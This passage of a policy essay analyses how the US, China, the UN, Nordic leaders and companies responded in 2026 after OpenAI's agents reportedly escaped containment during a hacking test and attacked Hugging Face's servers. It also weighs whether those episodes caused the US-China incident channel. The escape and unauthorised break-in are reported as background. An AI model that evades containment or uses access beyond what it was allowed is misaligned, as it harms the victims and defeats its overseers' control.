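| Congressional inquiries | From summer | Members of both chambers, OpenAI and Anthropic | Congress can compel answers, but these began as requests |
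| Incident channel and dialogue | 25 September | The US and China | Political commitment, judging by the published texts |
| Understanding on military decisions | 19 November | The US and China | Reportedly unwritten; no sign that either side meant to be bound |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September | 22 leaders at first, more later | Political commitment |
| White House accord | 29 September | The US government and six companies | Voluntary |
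| Guidance on AI incidents | 16 October | Three US agencies | Voluntary advice |
| Security Council session | 23 September | Council members and invited speakers | A debate, which creates no obligation by itself |
| White House monitoring | 23 July | The US government | None |

The US government's first recorded response was to monitor the situation. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported this two days after OpenAI's admission. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and in September Senator Josh Hawley began investigating the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Congress could have gone further by passing the AI Kill Switch Act, but the bill was still in committee in late November.

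In the White House accord, six companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Breaking this promise would be embarrassing but legal. The October guidance is voluntary too. Both are domestic measures, and neither gives a foreign government any right to information about an American company's agents.

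The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the declaration of 21 September. News reports disagree about how many countries joined. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 political leaders, including Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries and the Commission. Reports of 22 countries probably count the Commission as one. By 25 September the number had risen to 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The early signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

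The signatories want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. As Hindustan Times points out, the declaration does not create an agency or specify those levels. The tests it calls mandatory would be required only if a government passed a law. The signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down AI development, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, which draws on a Politico interview with Stubb and Støre.

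Two days later the UN Security Council held a session on AI at France's request. The Council could make law faster than any treaty conference, because its resolutions can bind every UN member. In April 2004, 12 weeks after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to passing on nuclear technology, it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. But the United States had already called for such a resolution the previous September, before Khan confessed. A binding resolution on AI would also need all five permanent members to vote for it or abstain. Four of them (the United States, China, Britain and France) had not signed the declaration at its launch, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) does not list the fifth, Russia, among the early signatories either.

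### What the United States and China agreed

Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet on the results of Xi Jinping's state visit. In it, the White House announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and said the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House did not define an incident.

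China's official text is almost the same but uses "AI" throughout, and it puts the next exchange "in November". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both versions. The American fact sheet presents "super intelligence" as a term the two leaders agreed on, but China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept its own.

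Two governments that publish separate texts and use different names for their dialogue have probably not concluded a treaty. Form alone doesn't settle the matter, because the signed minutes of the Gulf ministers' meeting turned out to be binding. But neither text contains a duty to report, a deadline or a dispute procedure. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's networks and nobody used the channel, the injured government could call this bad faith, but it would struggle to identify a legal obligation that the other side had breached.

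The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November is weaker still because it was reportedly never written down. It would keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described it in a television interview. According to Rediff (2026), he said the two presidents had also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. An oral promise can bind a state if the state intends to be bound. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. The Danes had a record of the exact words, but the public has only one participant's summary of what Trump and Xi said.

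Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its written account of the meeting. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of military decisions but is less well documented. The earlier agreement came 20 months before the Hugging Face break-in, so leaders evidently do not need an episode of that kind to make such a promise.

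### Whether the channel works

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrased Bessent as saying on 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, that the two countries were "establishing" the channel. A week later, the dialogue was still due to meet before the end of the month. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government had reported using the channel by then, so it is best treated as a plan. It is also unclear whether the November meeting took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but their conversation was not a meeting of specialists who could work out a reporting procedure.

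Sources conflict on whether the dialogue had met before the November session. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called that session the "next round", and the White House spoke of the "next exchange", which suggests that both counted earlier talks. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* called it the inaugural session. Officials had discussed AI the weekend before the summit, in consultations that *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) presents as part of trade talks.

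The hardest technical choice is what should count as an incident. Stan reports that at those pre-summit talks the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

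The difference would have mattered in July if the victim had been Chinese. Triolo's threshold would have required a warning as soon as OpenAI's agents entered the victim's servers, while Chan's would probably not have required one, since the agents did no serious damage. A channel used only to report serious harm would not carry news of most contained episodes, including those that reveal a new danger early enough for other governments to prepare.

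Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report. In July, an American official with a working line to Beijing would have had nothing to send for 12 days, because OpenAI took that long after the agents escaped to discover that they had attacked Hugging Face. Even then, no federal law specific to AI incidents would have required OpenAI to tell that official before it told the public.

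A secure line also works only if the other side is willing to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line. Triolo thought an AI channel could remain useful when relations are tense, depending on how well it protected sensitive information. A report detailed enough to help defenders might also reveal how an agent broke in.

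None of these texts opens treaty negotiations, though the declaration asks states to explore an institution, which could lead to negotiations. One binding AI treaty already exists, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it that month, but China did not. Governments negotiated it over about two years without a famous AI disaster to prompt them. It exempts activities that protect national security, and it was not written to deal with an agent that escapes from one country and attacks computers in another.

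### What governments and companies want

The United States accepts talks with China but opposes an international regulator. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote after the summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a statement that Stan quotes. The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. Its position is consistent, because an incident channel lets each government decide what to do with a warning, while a regulator might tell American companies what they could build. The position also leaves room for a narrow binding agreement like the one the United States signed in 1963.

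Some American officials were less keen on even a modest change. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Weeks earlier, he had asked American companies not to slow down, Mint reported in *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In Congress, by contrast, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

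China wants talks with Washington and a central role for the UN. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an "important pathway" for governing AI and said China was ready to continue them, Yeni Şafak reported. Yet China did not sign a declaration proposing an institution within the UN framework. It may have objected to provisions on testing and verification, or may prefer to lead its own initiative. In 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai.

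France's position looks similar. It called the Security Council session, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that states should strengthen safeguards without delay and organise the governance of AI worldwide. But Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France was missing from the declaration. ChannelNews suggests that France and others may have wanted to initiate their own text rather than sign someone else's. It also reports that the British prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. That plan would conflict with the American request that the G20 leave AI alone, unless the United States changed its position.

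Finland and Norway want the most ambitious institution, which Støre compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency in News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a similar body within the UN but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN's involvement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to build on existing international mechanisms while exploring a new institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), but he cannot compel them to negotiate.

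The nuclear agency is an encouraging precedent for this kind of institution, but it took discouragingly long to set up. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, states approved its statute in October 1956, and it came into being in July 1957, more than three and a half years after his speech. Governments founded it to share civilian nuclear technology while stopping others from using it for weapons, not in response to a reactor accident.

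In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that governments should not wait for a worldwide agreement because it would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and the laws against hacking, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness. Domestic enforcement would be faster than a treaty, but it would do less about developers elsewhere, and hacking laws that require intent are hard to apply when an agent breaks in without instructions.

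Several AI companies say they want international rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Security Council that states should begin with agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed ways to check that states keep their commitments, common tests for loss-of-control risks, and a way for states to notify one another of serious incidents. The ban would avoid the dispute over who leads in AI, because no major government admits to wanting biological weapons, but it would do little to stop an agent from escaping a test.

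In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) is more sceptical about starting with an agreement among many parties. McKee examined fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. McKee therefore wants individual laboratories to start by publishing who can stop a project, with contracts, an independent body and law to follow. The finding suggests that voluntary steps in 2026 could be an early stage of law, but it does not show how often such steps become treaties. Companies might also use voluntary steps to persuade governments that no treaty is necessary.

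### How much the episodes caused

The American and Chinese governments announced the channel 66 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two other explanations also fit the timing, so the short interval alone does not show that the attack led to the channel.

One is the summit itself, where officials looking for one more result could easily have chosen AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, two months before the break-in, announced that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn. Officials had already discussed a protocol on AI at the Beijing summit that month, and American and Chinese officials had held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The September visit produced a long list of results, including two pandas for an American zoo and lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

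The other explanation is pressure from inside the industry. The heads of leading laboratories called for a slower pace in September, and Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China. By June, OpenAI had already joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, Gizmodo reported. Executives also warned the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, about powerful models. Capacity attributes new concern around the G7 meeting to the release of models with advanced hacking abilities. At that time, nobody outside OpenAI knew about its agents' misbehaviour.

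In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace AI development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text. The signatories feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would outrun human control. They did not mention the break-in, though it was relevant to some of their arguments. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that one signatory, the computer scientist Dawn Song, cited ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they escaped.

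The organisers' statements suggest two different motives for the declaration of 21 September. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got round safeguards and entered real computer networks, and enikos.gr reports that they referred to the Hugging Face attack. But Støre told a Norwegian newspaper that the initiative was a response to concerns voiced by people at AI companies. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published five days before the launch, he argues that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. The article links his calls to other leaders with public warnings, including one from Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger.

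These accounts are compatible. The episodes could have made insiders more worried, or made people outside the industry take insiders' worries more seriously, and the insiders could then have persuaded Støre. An episode can be a trigger even if it acts through other people's warnings, but not if those people would have issued the same warnings in September anyway.

A short formula shows how the alternatives affect the claim. Let p₁ be the chance of an agreement on a channel by the end of September, given the episodes, and p₀ the chance without them. Assume that the episodes could only have helped. Then, once the agreement has happened, the chance that it would not have happened by that date without the episodes is

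(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose that the chance of the channel being created, given the episodes, was 80 per cent (p₁). If the summit and the industry's warnings alone would have produced it 60 per cent of the time (p₀), the chance that the episodes made the difference is 25 per cent. If p₀ was only 20 per cent, that chance rises to 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute is mostly about p₀, and the order of events is very weak evidence about p₀.

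The dialogue seems more likely than the channel to have happened without the summer's episodes. The two governments had held AI talks before, and a promise to keep talking is easy to announce at a summit. A channel for incidents is more specific, and it fits what happened in the summer. In May the officials' stated concern was that criminals and terrorists might misuse a model. By late September Bessent was suggesting that the talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Yeni Şafak, although he still mentioned non-state groups. Xi spoke instead of guarding against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", in remarks from his meeting with Trump quoted by ChinaTechNews. If Chinese officials agreed to the channel mainly because of misuse, the summer's episodes may have persuaded only the American side.

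### What would separate the causes

The most useful evidence would be drafts of the American and Chinese proposals from before 21 July. If the protocol that officials discussed in May already included a way to report accidents, the episodes probably added little beyond urgency. If the idea first appeared in August, in a memo that cited Hugging Face, the case that the episodes triggered it would be much stronger.

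A change of position would be even stronger evidence. Some government department may have opposed a channel in the spring, perhaps because a warning could expose secrets, and then dropped its objection after the break-in. Interviews with the officials involved could reveal this, but researchers should check them against records from the time, since officials may prefer to say they were responding to a danger rather than filling a gap in a summit programme.

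The date when Stubb and Støre first discussed the Nordic declaration is important for working out what prompted it. A draft from late July would suggest it was the break-in, while one from after 12 September, when Amodei published his essay, would suggest it was the laboratory heads. Earlier drafts might also show whether the passage about AI systems entering real networks was there from the start or was added later to support an argument about something else.

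The timing of work after September could also help show what drives the channel. The September results included plans for Trump and Xi to meet twice more in 2026, first in China and then in the United States. If officials advance the channel only in the days before such meetings, the summits are probably the reason. Progress soon after a new escape, with no summit near, would be better evidence that the episodes can prompt the two governments to act.
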